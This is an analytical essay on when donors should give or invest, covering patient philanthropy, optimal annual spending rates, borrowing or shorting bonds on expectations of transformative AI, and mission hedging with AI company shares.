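Land prices are a more concrete example. Trammell says that a 100-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright. Someone who buys the land and sells a 100-year lease on it therefore gets the use of the land after year 100 for about a tenth of the full price. That price is fair only if buyers' annual discount rate is about 2.3 percentage points higher than the annual rent growth they expect.

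Trammell also calculated how long a fund would have to wait before giving to ordinary investors in rich countries did more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. With a return of 4.4% and growth of 2%, the wait was 279 years. By then the investors would be about 250 times richer, but the fund would be about 165,000 times bigger. Trammell doesn't recommend this, but uses the example to show that waiting can do more good even if poverty disappears and nobody finds anything better to fund. The example does assume that extra money still does some good for people that rich.

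All of this depends on the gap between the return and the rising cost of helping people, which bond yields indicate only roughly. For people like the investors, the gap is r − σg. With a yield (r) of 3.24% and growth (g) of 2%, it is 2.24 points if σ is 0.5, 1.24 points if σ is 1, and −0.76 points if σ is 2. At the end of 2022 it was negative even with σ at 1. A donor who wants a bigger gap has to buy shares, and part of the return on shares is compensation for risk. The 7% a year that American shares have earned over the past century also overstates the return on shares in general, because it leaves out countries such as Russia, where investors lost everything. Trammell uses a lower figure partly for that reason.

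Whether to save also depends on how patient other donors are. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studied causes whose funders differ in patience. In the simplest settings, the less patient funders pay for everything early on and the patient ones pay for everything later. Suppose, for example, that other donors spend $100 million on a cause this year and 3% less each year after. In fifty years they will be spending about $22 million. If the good an extra dollar does is inversely proportional to total spending, a dollar will then do about 4.6 times as much good as it does now. A dollar saved at a 5% return will also have grown to about $11.50. Even with a 2% chance each year of losing the money, waiting does about 19 times as much good on average as giving now.

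That example works only if the other donors run down their budgets. In a cause that is attracting new money, spending rises over time and donors who give early have the advantage.

### The best share to spend each year

How fast a donor should spend depends on the return r, the donor's discount rate δ, and η, which measures how quickly the good done by an extra dollar falls as spending rises. The discount rate is how much less the donor values giving for each year it is delayed, including for the chance that the money disappears or becomes useless. If the donor spends c in a year, an extra dollar does good in proportion to 1/c^η. Doubling the year's spending cuts the good an extra dollar does by 43% if η is 0.8, by half if η is 1, and by 65% if η is 1.5.

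The plan is as good as it can be when moving a dollar from this year to next makes no difference:

1/c₀^η = [(1 + r)/(1 + δ)] × 1/c₁^η

This is the household's condition with new letters, and it implies that spending should grow at about (r − δ)/η a year. Meanwhile, a fund that earns r and pays out a share s grows at r − s. If the share is the same every year, spending and the fund must grow at the same rate. So r − s = (r − δ)/η, and

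s = r − (r − δ)/η = [δ + (η − 1)r]/η

Dickens (2020), in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, uses this formula and credits the original result to Ramsey and this version of it to Trammell. With δ at 5%, the best shares are:

| Return | η = 0.8 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 3.75% | 5% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 1.25% | 5% | 10% |

When the return equals δ, the donor spends exactly what the fund earns and gives the same amount every year, whatever η is. At a 20% return, the best plan depends on η. A donor with $100 million and η at 1.5 should spend $10 million in the first year and raise the amount by 10% a year. Saving more would shift money to later years, when spending will already be so high that an extra dollar does little. With η at 0.8, the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly as spending rises, so the donor should start at $1.25 million and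 raise spending by almost 19% a year. Annual spending under this plan overtakes the first plan's after about 27 years. With η at 1, the two effects of a higher return cancel, and the return doesn't change the share of the fund the donor should spend each year.

At a return of 25%, the share in the first column falls to zero. Above 25%, no plan is best, because the donor could always do better by waiting another year.

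η for a real cause would be hard to measure precisely enough to distinguish 0.8 from 1.5. So a donor who knows only that returns will be high can't tell whether to spend more or less.

The formula also assumes that a cause has one funder, or several who coordinate. Someone who gives $10,000 to a field that spends $500 million a year doesn't noticeably change how much good the next dollar does. Such a donor's choice is closer to all or nothing. It is better to wait if the return is higher than the yearly percentage fall in the good a dollar can do, and to give now if it is lower.

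Dickens estimated δ from its parts. Estimates of extinction risk implied at most about 0.26% a year, and the chance of a government seizing the money was perhaps 0.1%. Trammell had looked briefly at long-lived foundations and guessed that about 0.5% a year fail or drift from their purpose. But Dickens's survey evidence suggested that about 10% of committed individual donors drop out each year, which is a good reason for individuals to give soon or hand the money to an institution.

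The figures for AI are the most out of date. In 2020, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043, which implies about a 3% chance each year. A donor who now sees a 50% chance that AI will make money useless within five years would have a δ of about 13% a year from that risk alone. But AI would make money useless only if it caused extinction or created such abundance that nobody needed help. Dickens thought it likely that an advanced AI could continue using people's savings to do good.

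### What the extra return pays for

Suppose the return goes up from 5% to 20%. The table kept δ at 5%, but whatever raised the return may also have raised δ.

If investors demand the extra 15 points because there is a 15% chance each year that everyone dies, δ also rises to 20%. The formula then gives a spending rate of 20% for every value of η, so the donor should spend four times as fast as before, and the fund stays the same size for as long as the world lasts. Trammell argues that a known extinction risk of 1% a year is no reason to move spending from next year to this one, because the interest rate rises by about 1% to compensate. The two results are consistent because spending still grows at (r − δ)/η each year, but it starts from a higher level since the fund earns more while the world survives.

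Bond yields in 2026 include no compensation that large. A donor who sees a 15% yearly danger that investors ignore has a δ of 20% but still earns a 5% return. The best share to spend each year is then about 24% if η is 0.8 and 15% if η is 1.5.

If the extra return comes from growth that the recipients fully share, and σ is 1, δ again rises to 20% and the donor should again spend 20%. If the recipients get only half of the extra growth, δ is 12.5% and the best share to spend is between 10.6% and 15%, depending on η. If they get none of it, the table's figures still apply. If AI destroys people's wages, as in Maresca's 2026 model, a dollar may do more good later than now.

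For donors who want to prevent extinction, it is unclear even whether a higher return means spending less or more. *A simple case for patient philanthropy* points out that there is no simple model or finding on how the cost of reducing extinction risk changes over time.

Growth makes other donors richer too. If their spending grows by b a year, the good done by a small donor's extra dollar falls by about ηb a year. If the return is 20%, δ is 5%, b is 15% and η is 0.8, the fall is 12%, so waiting a year gains 3%. Waiting gains nothing if η is 1 and loses 7.5% if η is 1.5. Donors can easily overlook this effect because they see their own balances but not everyone else's.

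If 8 of the 15 extra points compensate investors for extinction risk and 4 reflect growth that the recipients share, then δ is 17% and only 3 points are a real gain. The best share is then 20 − 3/η percent, or between 16% and 18% for the values of η in the table. Those 3 points might come from investors' impatience, a risk that the donor can bear more easily than investors can, or a mistake in the price.

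In *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate*, Dickens suggests that instead of guessing δ, donors infer ordinary investors' discount rate from market returns and adjust it for how donors differ from those investors. This avoids estimating the chance of extinction directly, but donors still have to separate impatience from expected growth and fear of disaster, which economists studying bond yields have not managed to do.

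### Waiting to learn

A donor may also wait to find better uses for the money. Suppose there is a 20% chance that research over the next ten years will find a charity five times as good as today's best. If it doesn't, the donor can fund today's best, provided it still needs money. On average, a dollar given in ten years would do 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 times as much good as a dollar given now, which is equivalent to an extra return of about 6% a year.

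How this should change spending depends on what the donor learns. Sometimes people find a cheaper way to do the same job. The charity evaluator GiveWell for a while estimated that its top recommendation saved a life for about $3,400. By the time of the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell cited another GiveWell recommendation at about $2,000. Finding a cheaper method has exactly the same effect as a higher r, because each dollar buys more of the same thing, with the same diminishing returns.

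At other times people discover that a different goal is worth more. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, described how many effective altruists had moved from global health to reducing the risk of extinction within a decade. If they were right to switch, every later dollar does more good, however many of them there are. That works like a lower δ. With r and δ both starting at 5%, 3% of learning a year has these effects on the best share to spend:

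| What the donor learns | η = 0.8 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Cheaper ways to do the same job | 4.25% | 5% | 6% |
| Goals that are worth more | 1.25% | 2% | 3% |

Learning about goals is therefore a more dependable reason to wait than a high return, since it lowers spending whatever η is.

It is less clear how much donors can expect to learn by waiting. Development economics has changed its methods several times in a few decades, and Trammell sees no reason to think the changes are over. Lempel replied that donors in the 1950s and 1960s could have worked on preventing nuclear war or eradicating smallpox, which still look like excellent choices. Learning also takes research, and a donor who waits without funding any is relying on others to pay for it.

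### Letting recipients do the investing

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why the donor should be the one to invest. Poor people who received $10 billion today could put it in shares that earn 7% a year and have about $8.7 trillion in a century, the same amount the donor would have had. They would presumably spend the money sooner only if they preferred to.

Trammell replied that people care less about their own future and their descendants than a patient donor would. Most of the people who would gain from waiting have not been born, so the preferences of today's recipients don't settle whether a donor should wait. Donors can't resolve this disagreement by looking at interest rates, because it is about whose wishes they should follow.

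Poor households may also earn a higher return than a fund, at least for a while. Suppose a family spends a gift on tools and a metal roof that return 15% a year for ten years, after which the gains spread through the local economy and grow by 2% a year. A fund that earns 5% needs about 41 years to catch up. A donor planning ten years ahead would therefore do better by giving to the family now.

The critic also calculated that waiting could save fewer lives. At GiveWell's estimate of $3,000 to $5,500 per life saved, $10 billion saves at least 1.8 million people now. In a century, the fund would have grown 868-fold to $8.7 trillion, but if poor countries are by then as rich as the US is today, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, at least 1,360 times as much as now. The fund would then save fewer than 1.2 million people. This result depends on poor countries catching up, and many are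 not yet doing so. A fund could also switch to another cause once saving lives became so expensive.

### Gifts that are investments

Much of what donors fund, such as training researchers, developing ideas and recruiting new donors, is meant to produce more resources later. If a dollar spent on recruitment brings in four dollars of donations after ten years, it has earned about 15% a year, more than shares usually do. Trammell called this a good point. The formula still holds, but r should be the best return available anywhere, and "spending" should cover only gifts that produce no further resources for the cause.

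The usual reply is that such growth ends. A movement eventually runs out of people who might join, so starting earlier may only bring the same growth forward. Whether that matters depends on whether the resources stay with people who share the donor's goals. The gains from a cash transfer spread to people with no particular interest in those goals. But new supporters who stay committed can invest in shares once further recruitment is no longer worthwhile, so an early start keeps its advantage.

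### Keeping a fund going

Benjamin Franklin left money for Boston and Philadelphia to invest over a couple of centuries. According to Trammell, Philadelphia spent its share after about a hundred years, and Boston kept its share in low-return municipal bonds. American foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year, so a donor who wanted to spend only 1.25% a year would have to use another legal form, such as a trust. If a fund has a 0.5% chance of ending each year, as Trammell guesses, it has an even chance of lasting about 139 years.

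In the blog post *Let Us Give To Future*, the economist Robin Hanson predicted that patient funds would make investment a large share of world income, and that interest rates would then fall, limiting the funds' own returns. Trammell sees this as a reason to start investing now, while impatient people still set the rates. Critics worry more about how much power the funds would have by then, and doubt that governments would allow it.

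### Returns and dangers that change

Dickens's formula assumes a constant, risk-free return, and Dickens warns that other assumptions could change the answer. Trammell argues that uncertainty about long-run returns favors waiting. A sure 5% a year turns a dollar into about $130 over a century. An even chance of 0% or 10% gives $1 or about $13,800, an average of almost $6,900. But the average is the right measure only if a donor's money does as much good per dollar in large amounts as in small ones. With η at 1, the gamble is slightly worse than the sure 5%, because so much of the money arrives when the donor already has plenty.

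Yearly ups and downs in returns lower the r in the formula by about half of η times the variance of returns. For stocks with an average return of 5% and a standard deviation of 16 points, an η of 1.5 lowers r by about 1.9 points, and the best share of the fund to spend each year falls from 5% to 4.4%.

The danger may change much more than the return does. People who fear AI often think the next few years are the riskiest. Dickens finds that donors should spend more while δ is high, but that reasonable models disagree about how much more. For example, if η is 1 and δ is 20% for five years and 1% after that, a donor who assumed that δ would stay at 20% forever would spend 20% a year. The best share to spend now is only about 2.5%, because there is a 37% chance of getting through the five years, after which the money would be useful for a very long time.

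That answer assumes a dollar is equally useful before and after the danger. If a dollar does ten times as much good in the dangerous years, because it can help prevent the catastrophe, the best share is about 15%. Trammell expects moments of unusual influence, such as the writing of a lasting constitution, to recur over the centuries, and wants donors to have money ready for them. William MacAskill argued in 2019 that this century was unlikely to be the most influential. He has since proposed saving for the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research.

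### A slow or a fast takeoff

An earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum applied the case for waiting directly to AI. It assumed a slow takeoff, in which AI transforms the economy over years instead of weeks or months. If listed companies lead the research and their shareholders keep much of the profit, a donor who holds those shares could earn an exceptional return and give far more later. With a fast takeoff, there would be no time to collect the profits or use them, so the donor should give to AI safety work now. (Choosing assets because they pay off in particular scenarios is a separate strategy, known as mission hedging.)

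A commenter pointed out that the donor also needs time to spend the money. In one common definition of a slow takeoff, the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A fund that kept pace would earn about 19% a year, close to the bottom row of the first table. After those four years, though, the donor might have twice the money and only a year or two to spend it. A donor with $10 million could spend $2 million a year for five years, or wait and spend $20 million over two. With η at 1, an extra dollar spent after waiting does a fifth as much good as one spent under the steady plan. Each saved dollar has become two, so at the margin saving a dollar does 40% as much good as spending it under the steady plan. The post's author replied in 2021, after more thought, that they were confident of using the gains well enough to make up for the delay.

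## Borrowing now or betting on higher rates: advice for donors who think the market is wrong

Patient donors gain by waiting because they discount the future less than other investors do. A donor who expects transformative AI much sooner than other investors do discounts the future more, which reverses the advice to wait, as Chow and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Such a donor could borrow while real rates are low and fund good work immediately, which they called "impatient philanthropy". Or the donor could bet that real rates will rise once other investors also expect transformative AI sooner.

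### Borrowing to give now

Chow and colleagues illustrate the first option with an extreme case, in which someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. If this person borrows $10 at a real rate of 0%, they expect to repay only $5 on average. They would expect to gain by borrowing at any real rate below 100%.

For a longer loan, let q be the chance that extinction or abundance makes the debt irrelevant before it falls due. Let a be the good a dollar does now, divided by the good it would do at repayment. A donor who borrows for T years at real rate r comes out ahead if

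a > (1 − q)(1 + r)^T

According to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026), ten-year US government bonds paid a real interest rate of 2.91% on December 2. At that rate, a donor who borrows a dollar owes $1.33 after ten years. If a is 1, the loan is worthwhile only if q is above 25%.

Few donors can borrow that cheaply, but one who owns Treasury bonds can get the same result by selling them and giving the money away. The cost is the 2.91% the bonds would have earned. For a foundation with an endowment, impatient philanthropy therefore mostly means spending savings faster.

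Donors without savings have to persuade a lender. Large financial companies can borrow for three months at only about 0.2 percentage points more than the government. But the prime rate, which banks use to set rates on many business loans, was 7.00% when three-month Treasury bills yielded 4.33%. After expected inflation, 7% is a real rate of about 4.7%. If it stayed there for ten years, the donor would owe $1.59, after inflation, for each dollar borrowed, and borrowing would be worthwhile only if q were above 37%. But if a dollar does 1.6 times as much good now as it would in ten years, borrowing is worthwhile even with no chance of catastrophe.

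Lenders also want income or property that they can claim if the borrower stops paying. A charity that plans to spend everything within five years has neither. Lenders usually want regular payments too. A donor who borrows $100,000 at 7% and repays it in equal amounts over thirty years pays about $8,060 a year. If the world ends after five years, the donor will have paid about $40,300 by then.

The interest on many business loans moves with the prime rate, so a donor who borrows this way and correctly predicts higher rates would have to pay them. A fixed-rate mortgage avoids this, and American homeowners can usually refinance if rates fall. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum knew investors who expected transformative AI soon and liked cheap 30-year mortgages for this sort of reason.

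### How a bet against bonds pays

An investor can bet that yields will rise by selling bonds short, which means borrowing bonds, selling them, and buying them back later, at a lower price if yields have risen. If the yield on a 30-year real bond with a single payment at maturity rises by one percentage point, its price falls by 26% (with continuous compounding, it is multiplied by e^(−0.3), or 0.74). Someone who sold $100,000 of these bonds short would make about $26,000. If the yield fell by a point instead, the price would rise by 35% and they would lose about $35,000.

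Chow and colleagues suggested that small investors short LTPZ, a fund of long-dated TIPS, or buy a fund that bets against ordinary Treasury bonds, such as TBF, TBT (which doubles the bet) or TTT (which triples it). Using a straight-line approximation, Chow and colleagues calculated that a rise in yields of three percentage points would cut the price of LTPZ by 60%. They acknowledged that a proper estimate would allow for the curve in bond prices, and doing so gives a fall closer to 45%.

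A short position in bonds costs money to hold because the short seller owes whatever the bond earns. In December 2026, a 30-year TIPS yielded 3.28% after inflation, while three-month Treasury bills yielded about 2.2% after expected inflation. The short seller loses the difference, about 1.1 percentage points a year, plus a fee for borrowing the bond.

Short sellers also have to be able to cover temporary losses. The broker holds the money from the sale as security and demands more if the bond's price rises. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) reports that the ordinary 30-year yield fell by 0.37 points between October 5 and November 23. A similar fall in the yield of a bond with a single payment in thirty years would raise its price by about 12%. A short seller who had sold such bonds worth three times their capital would have lost more than a third of that capital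 in seven weeks, and might have had to close the position even if yields later rose.

Investors in short funds can't lose more than they put in, but these funds reset their bets every day. If bonds rise by 2% one day and return to their starting price the next, a triple short fund loses 6% and then gains 5.9%, ending 0.5% down. ProShares warns in *UltraPro Short 20+ Year Treasury* that such differences can become large over longer periods. Its triple short fund, TTT, has lost 9.04% a year since it opened in March 2012, which would wipe out about three quarters of an investment, even though 30-year real yields are now far above that month's 0.87%.

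An investor who bets on higher rates too early can lose nearly everything. TBT fell by 95% between June 2008 and August 2020, according to Total Real Returns (2026), a website that tracks funds.

### The trillion dollars

Chow and colleagues based their estimate of $1 trillion at stake in US government bonds on the roughly $17 trillion of these bonds held by private investors. The bonds would lose about 4% of their value for each one-point rise in yields. A three-point rise, roughly the effect of Cotra's timelines in their model, would therefore cost bondholders 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run accounted for 55% of that loss, so if only their yields rose, the loss would be about $1.1 trillion, which Chow and colleagues rounded down.

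Bondholders would lose this amount, but anyone betting against them would win much less. To collect all of it, short sellers would have to sell every privately held long-term Treasury bond at today's price. Even far smaller sales would push yields up and reduce the profit on the next sale. The figure is more useful as a reason to expect somebody to look for the market's mistake, though they would also need to expect the profit to arrive while they could still use it.

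### A bet placed in January 2023

Suppose a donor had taken the advice when it appeared and sold short a 30-year real bond that pays $1,000 in January 2053. The table uses FRED's monthly average 30-year real yields and, for December 2, 2026, the Federal Reserve's figure. It uses 30-year yields throughout, even though the bond's remaining life shortens to 26 years. All amounts are in January 2023 dollars.

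| Date | 30-year real yield | Price of the bond | Gain since January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1.42% | $655 | – |
| October 2023 | 2.48% | $488 | $167 |
| September 2024 | 1.93% | $582 | $73 |
| May 2026 | 2.73% | $488 | $167 |
| December 2, 2026 | 3.28% | $430 | $225 |

The gain is 34% of the sale price, or about 8% a year, if the money from the sale kept up with inflation. The donor lost more than half of the first nine months' profit over the following year and didn't recover it until 2026.

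The trades that Chow and colleagues named did less well. LTPZ's bonds are less sensitive to yields than the one in the table, so the fund lost only about 19% after inflation between the start of 2023 and mid-November 2026, according to Total Real Returns. Anyone who shorts TIPS also has to pay the inflation adjustments. Before adjusting for inflation, the fund's yearly returns on Total Real Returns add up to a loss of only 6.7%. A short seller whose broker paid no interest on the proceeds would have made $6.70, less fees, for every $100 of the fund sold, in almost four years. The double short fund, TBT, gained about 34% by late August 2026.

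A donor who had instead borrowed for thirty years at a fixed rate would have gained much as the short seller in the table did, because the market value of the debt would have fallen with bond prices. The donor would also have had use of the money since 2023.

So the advice made money, but that is weak evidence that its reasoning was right. The bet was supposed to pay off because investors would come to expect transformative AI, and economists dispute whether AI had much to do with the rise in rates. Chow and colleagues doubted that AI explained the two-point rise of 2022. The rise since January 2023 is slightly smaller and took four times as long, so by the same standard it is weak evidence of AI's influence. The trade also had by far its best year in 2022, before the post appeared, when TBT gained 93%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already written publicly about betting against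 30-year government bonds.

### Winnings that arrive too late

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why anyone who expected transformative AI soon would make such a bet. The critic accepted, for the sake of argument, that money will be useless afterwards because people will be either dead or extremely rich. If a machine paid out $100 the day after transformative AI arrived, nobody would buy it on the last day before. Nobody would buy it a day earlier either, since they couldn't resell it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. An investor who sees AI coming would do better to spend more and take longer vacations than to tie up money until it is useless.

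But a few investors can't spend enough to move interest rates. The critic put the world's assets at $500 trillion or more and estimated that tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates responded. If that is right, rates could stay low even when the best-informed investors were sure that transformative AI was close. Low rates would then reflect the beliefs of ordinary savers in rich countries, and the 2023 inference from them would fail. The trade would also do worse, because the informed investors who were supposed to correct the price would have no reason to do so.

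The way firms pay traders may make this worse. In a comment on an appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, one reader noted that firms reward traders for finding shares that will go up. Firms don't pay them to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% and then tell clients to spend their money.

The critic underrates what informed investors can do. The machine pays out only after AI arrives, but someone who sells a bond gets the money today. An investor who expects money to be useless in ten years can sell 30-year bonds and buy five-year ones without consuming more. If enough investors did that, long-term yields would rise. Their influence therefore depends on their wealth, which is far more than they could consume in a year. It is still limited, because investors who expect no transformation will buy the bonds they sell.

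Borrowing avoids this objection. Chow and colleagues point out that a borrower gains from a loan that never has to be repaid, whether or not other investors see the catastrophe coming. Short selling depends on timing only because brokers hold the proceeds. A short seller who could spend them straight away would be in the same position as the borrower.

### Whether rates would move in time

Supporters of the trade reply that rates could rise years before AI transforms the economy, as more people come to expect it. Chow and colleagues thought the market would fail to correct in time only if AI killed everyone overnight and investors were also very bad at predicting it.

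The bet can be profitable on average even if an early correction is unlikely. Suppose a donor sells short $100 of the 30-year real bond at December 2026 rates. If the yield hasn't moved after five years, holding the position has cost about $6. If it has risen by three points, the donor has made about $54. If those were the only two possible outcomes, a 10% chance of the rise would be enough to break even on average. But yields also move for ordinary reasons, and a one-point fall would lose the donor almost $40.

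A 10% chance may be harder to reach than it sounds, because many people would have to become convinced, respond by saving less, and do both early enough for the donor to use the winnings. A commenter on the 2023 post worried that belief might spread to everyone open to the idea and then stall for years, leaving the bettors with nobody else to push yields up. Changing beliefs might even push yields down, since yields have tended to fall around model releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner.

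The reply also can't rely on money staying useful after AI arrives. Another commenter told the critic that many investors expect property rights to survive and are already betting on AI, mostly through shares because the returns are better. The critic agreed that this was more realistic. If savings still matter after AI arrives, late winnings would be worth having, but people would also have less reason to stop saving now, so rates would be less likely to rise.

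### What a donor could do with late money

The commenter who worried about stalled beliefs also doubted that many investors would want to end up with "8-figure assets but 3 years left of (normal) life". That is a poor reward for ten years of waiting if they spend money only on themselves, but a donor who funds AI safety work might want it. Three years before the transition, the donor could still hire researchers or pay for security, and their own comfort wouldn't limit how much was worth spending. If the transition took several years, money could also be useful during it.

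However, the bet pays off when many other people have just become convinced that AI is close, and some of them will be donors or governments. Suppose a successful bet turns $100 set aside as security into about $165 over five years, including interest. If total spending on the cause has tripled by then, and the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to that total, the $165 does only as much good as $55 would today. The bet then beats giving now only if the work has become at least 1.8 times as valuable for other reasons, for example because researchers can finally study the systems that pose the danger.

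Borrowing lets donors spend before other funders arrive, so it suits those who think the cause is most neglected now. Betting on higher rates suits donors who think the critical work will come later, but it makes money only if yields rise as AI approaches. In Maresca's 2026 model yields fall, so a donor could be right about AI and still lose the money shortly before it was needed.

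## Mission hedging: holding AI shares so that money arrives when it is most needed

Buying shares in AI companies looks like a more direct way to have money as transformative AI approaches than betting against bonds. If AI progresses faster than investors expect, the shares should rise just as safety work becomes urgent. This is a form of mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value in scenarios where the donor's cause most needs money.

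### Owning the companies you oppose

Mission hedging began as a strategy for foundations that oppose industries such as tobacco and oil. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Roth Tran (2017) asked whether a foundation should own shares in the industry it fights. Some foundations refuse to, while others keep their investing separate from their giving and buy whatever offers the best return for its risk. Roth Tran suggested owning more of the harmful companies than other investors do. A foundation that fights smoking would then have more money if smoking increased and tobacco shares rose, and would lose money if smoking died out and the money was no longer needed.

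In the model, the foundation invests its endowment, and then an unexpected event changes both share prices and the amount of harm. The foundation then spends everything on reducing the harm. Write V for the good an extra dollar does at that point, r_j for the return on the harmful company and r_k for the return on some other asset. Moving a dollar from k to j helps if the average of V × (r_j − r_k) is above zero. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much two things move together. So the condition is

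Cov(V, r_j − r_k) + (average of V) × (average of r_j − r_k) > 0

The second term is the ordinary comparison of returns. The first term is the reason to hedge, and it can make up for a lower return.

V rises with the harm in two kinds of case. In the first, the damage accelerates as the harm grows, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. In the second, the remedy removes a fixed fraction of the harm, as when an advertising campaign persuades a given fraction of smokers to quit and so helps more people when more people smoke. Neither case applies to a foundation that replaces fast food with fresh food if each dollar replaces the same number of meals however many people eat badly.

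Buying the shares would probably do little to help the industry. Roth Tran cites a model in which environmentally minded investors had to make up at least 20% of a polluting company's investors before they could make it cleaner, and most foundations are far too small for that. In an interview for the American Economic Association article *Mission insurance* (2019), Roth Tran also limited the advice to foundations with a specific opponent. A university has no special need for money when the climate gets worse, so it has no reason to hedge with oil shares.

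Hillebrandt (2018), in *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’*, extended the idea to donors in general, including those worried about AI, who would hold shares in big technology companies. Hillebrandt's example is a $1 million fund for fighting climate change. Oil shares earn the fund $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, while a diversified portfolio earns $50,000 either way. If $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life in the mild case and 100 in the severe one, then on average the oil shares buy 3,050 years and the diversified portfolio 2,750, even though the oil shares earn 30% less.

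Hillebrandt also attached conditions. The market has to be efficient enough that another investor would have bought the shares anyway. That holds for large listed companies but not for a start-up that might never have found other funding. The company should also cause the harm, because an asset that has merely moved with the harm in the past may stop doing so.

### Two worlds

Now take a donor who funds AI safety and thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. An ordinary fund turns a dollar into $1.30 in both worlds. An AI fund turns it into $2.00 if progress is fast and $0.50 if it is slow, an average of $1.25. If a dollar does v times as much good in the fast world as in the slow one, the AI fund is better when

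2.0v + 0.5 > 1.3v + 1.3

so v has to be above 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. The table counts the good a dollar does in the slow world as 1.

| v | Average good from the ordinary fund | Average good from the AI fund |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| 1.14 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3.90 | 5.25 |

With v at 2, Roth Tran's covariance term adds 0.375 and the lower average return subtracts 0.075, which gives the gain of 0.30 in the table.

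The advice reverses in the top row. Money may be nearly useless in the fast world because events move too quickly for anyone to spend it, or because AI has made everyone rich. The AI fund then gains money in the world where it does little good and loses money in the world where it would have helped, so the donor does half as much good as with the ordinary fund.

These figures apply to a small donor, whose own spending doesn't change how much good the next dollar does. A donor who pays for most of a field should hold a mixture. With η at 1 and v at 2, the best plan puts about 46% of the money in the AI fund, and the donor should put everything there only if v is above about 4.6. But the first dollar is worth moving into the AI fund once v passes 1.14, the same threshold as for a small donor.

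### Money that is worth more, and shares that are too cheap

Donors give two reasons for holding AI shares, often without distinguishing between them. One is that money does more good if AI progress is fast. The other is that investors underestimate AI, so the shares are too cheap.

It is easy to see why people confuse them. If the donor gives the fast world a probability p, the AI fund wins when

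v × p/(1 − p) > 1.14

Doubling v has the same effect as doubling the odds of fast progress. Even with v at 1, a donor who thinks fast progress has a 54% chance should choose the AI fund.

The two claims rest on different evidence, though. The first depends on what AI safety work will cost and achieve in each world. The second requires the donor to forecast AI better than the market does, and anyone who can do that should also buy AI shares with their personal savings. A donor who expects fast progress has no special reason to hedge if investors expect it too, because share prices already reflect it.

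### Dickens's model

In 2022 Dickens, who had earlier estimated the donor's discount rate, tested the first claim on its own, using a model in which AI shares earn no more on average than the American stock market. The donor starts with half their money in a poorly chosen "legacy" asset, such as shares in the company that made them rich, and half in a diversified portfolio. They sell a little of the legacy asset and can put the proceeds into either AI shares or more of the diversified portfolio.

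Dickens tried two versions of the diversified portfolio. One holds the world's shares and bonds. The other, a factor portfolio, is weighted toward types of investment that have historically done well, such as cheap shares and shares that have recently risen. Volatility in the table is the standard deviation of yearly returns.

| Asset | Average return | Volatility | Correlation with AI progress |
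|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy asset | 7% | 30% | 0.2 |
| World shares and bonds | 5% | 9% | 0.0 |
| Factor portfolio | 9% | 13% | −0.1 |
| AI shares | 7% | 25% | Varied |

In the model, AI shares have a correlation of 0.7 with the legacy asset. The portfolio of world shares and bonds has a correlation of 0.6 with both AI shares and the legacy asset, and the factor portfolio has a correlation of 0.5 with both. Returns and AI progress follow log-normal distributions, and the good a dollar does rises in proportion to AI progress. Dickens lists η as 1.5 in one place and 2 in another, and describes 2 as generous to hedging.

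The most important assumption is that the donor can borrow at 2% to invest more, until each investment has a volatility of 30%. World shares and bonds are steady enough that the donor can borrow $2.33 for every dollar of their own, which raises the average return to 12%. The factor portfolio returns about 19% with borrowing. AI shares are already volatile, so the donor can borrow only 20 cents per dollar, and the return is 8%.

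That leaves two unknowns, the volatility of AI progress and its correlation with AI shares. Dickens had three rough measures of the volatility. The revenues of American industries from 1973 to 2013 gave 18% to 20%, AI systems' scores on standard tests from 1985 to 2019 gave about 15%, and forecasts on Metaculus gave 4% to 9%.

The correlations were low. Across industries, revenue growth and share returns had an average correlation of 0.21, which fell to 0.04 after subtracting overall market movements. Chip shares had a correlation of 0.17 with AI test scores, barely above the S&P 500's 0.15. Their correlation with estimates of AI progress based on model size was higher, at 0.33 to 0.52. Dickens took 0.5 as the highest correlation a donor could hope for.

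Against the factor portfolio, hedging lost even with optimistic values for both unknowns. Against world shares and bonds, it depended on the combination:

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which AI shares win |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 or more |
| 15% | 0.3 or more |
| 10% | 0.5 or more |
| Below 10% | No plausible value |

A rough calculation shows where these thresholds come from. The leveraged world portfolio earns 4 points a year more than AI shares. But the donor already owns a lot of it, so buying more adds more risk than buying AI shares does. With η at 2, that extra risk offsets about 2.7 points of the higher return. For AI shares to be as good a purchase, their correlation with AI progress has to make up the other 1.3 points. The benefit from this correlation is roughly the correlation times the volatility of the shares times the volatility of AI progress. With a correlation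 of 0.3, share volatility of 30% and AI progress volatility of 15%, the benefit is 1.35 points, which is just enough.

So the result depends heavily on what the donor could earn elsewhere. If borrowing cost 3% instead of 2% and nothing else changed, the 4-point advantage would shrink to about 1.9 points, and AI shares would be the better investment even if they had no connection with AI progress. Short-term interest rates are much higher now than when Dickens wrote, but bond returns have risen too, and only the gap between returns and borrowing costs matters. Donors who can't borrow at all are in a similar position, and Dickens thought they should probably hedge.

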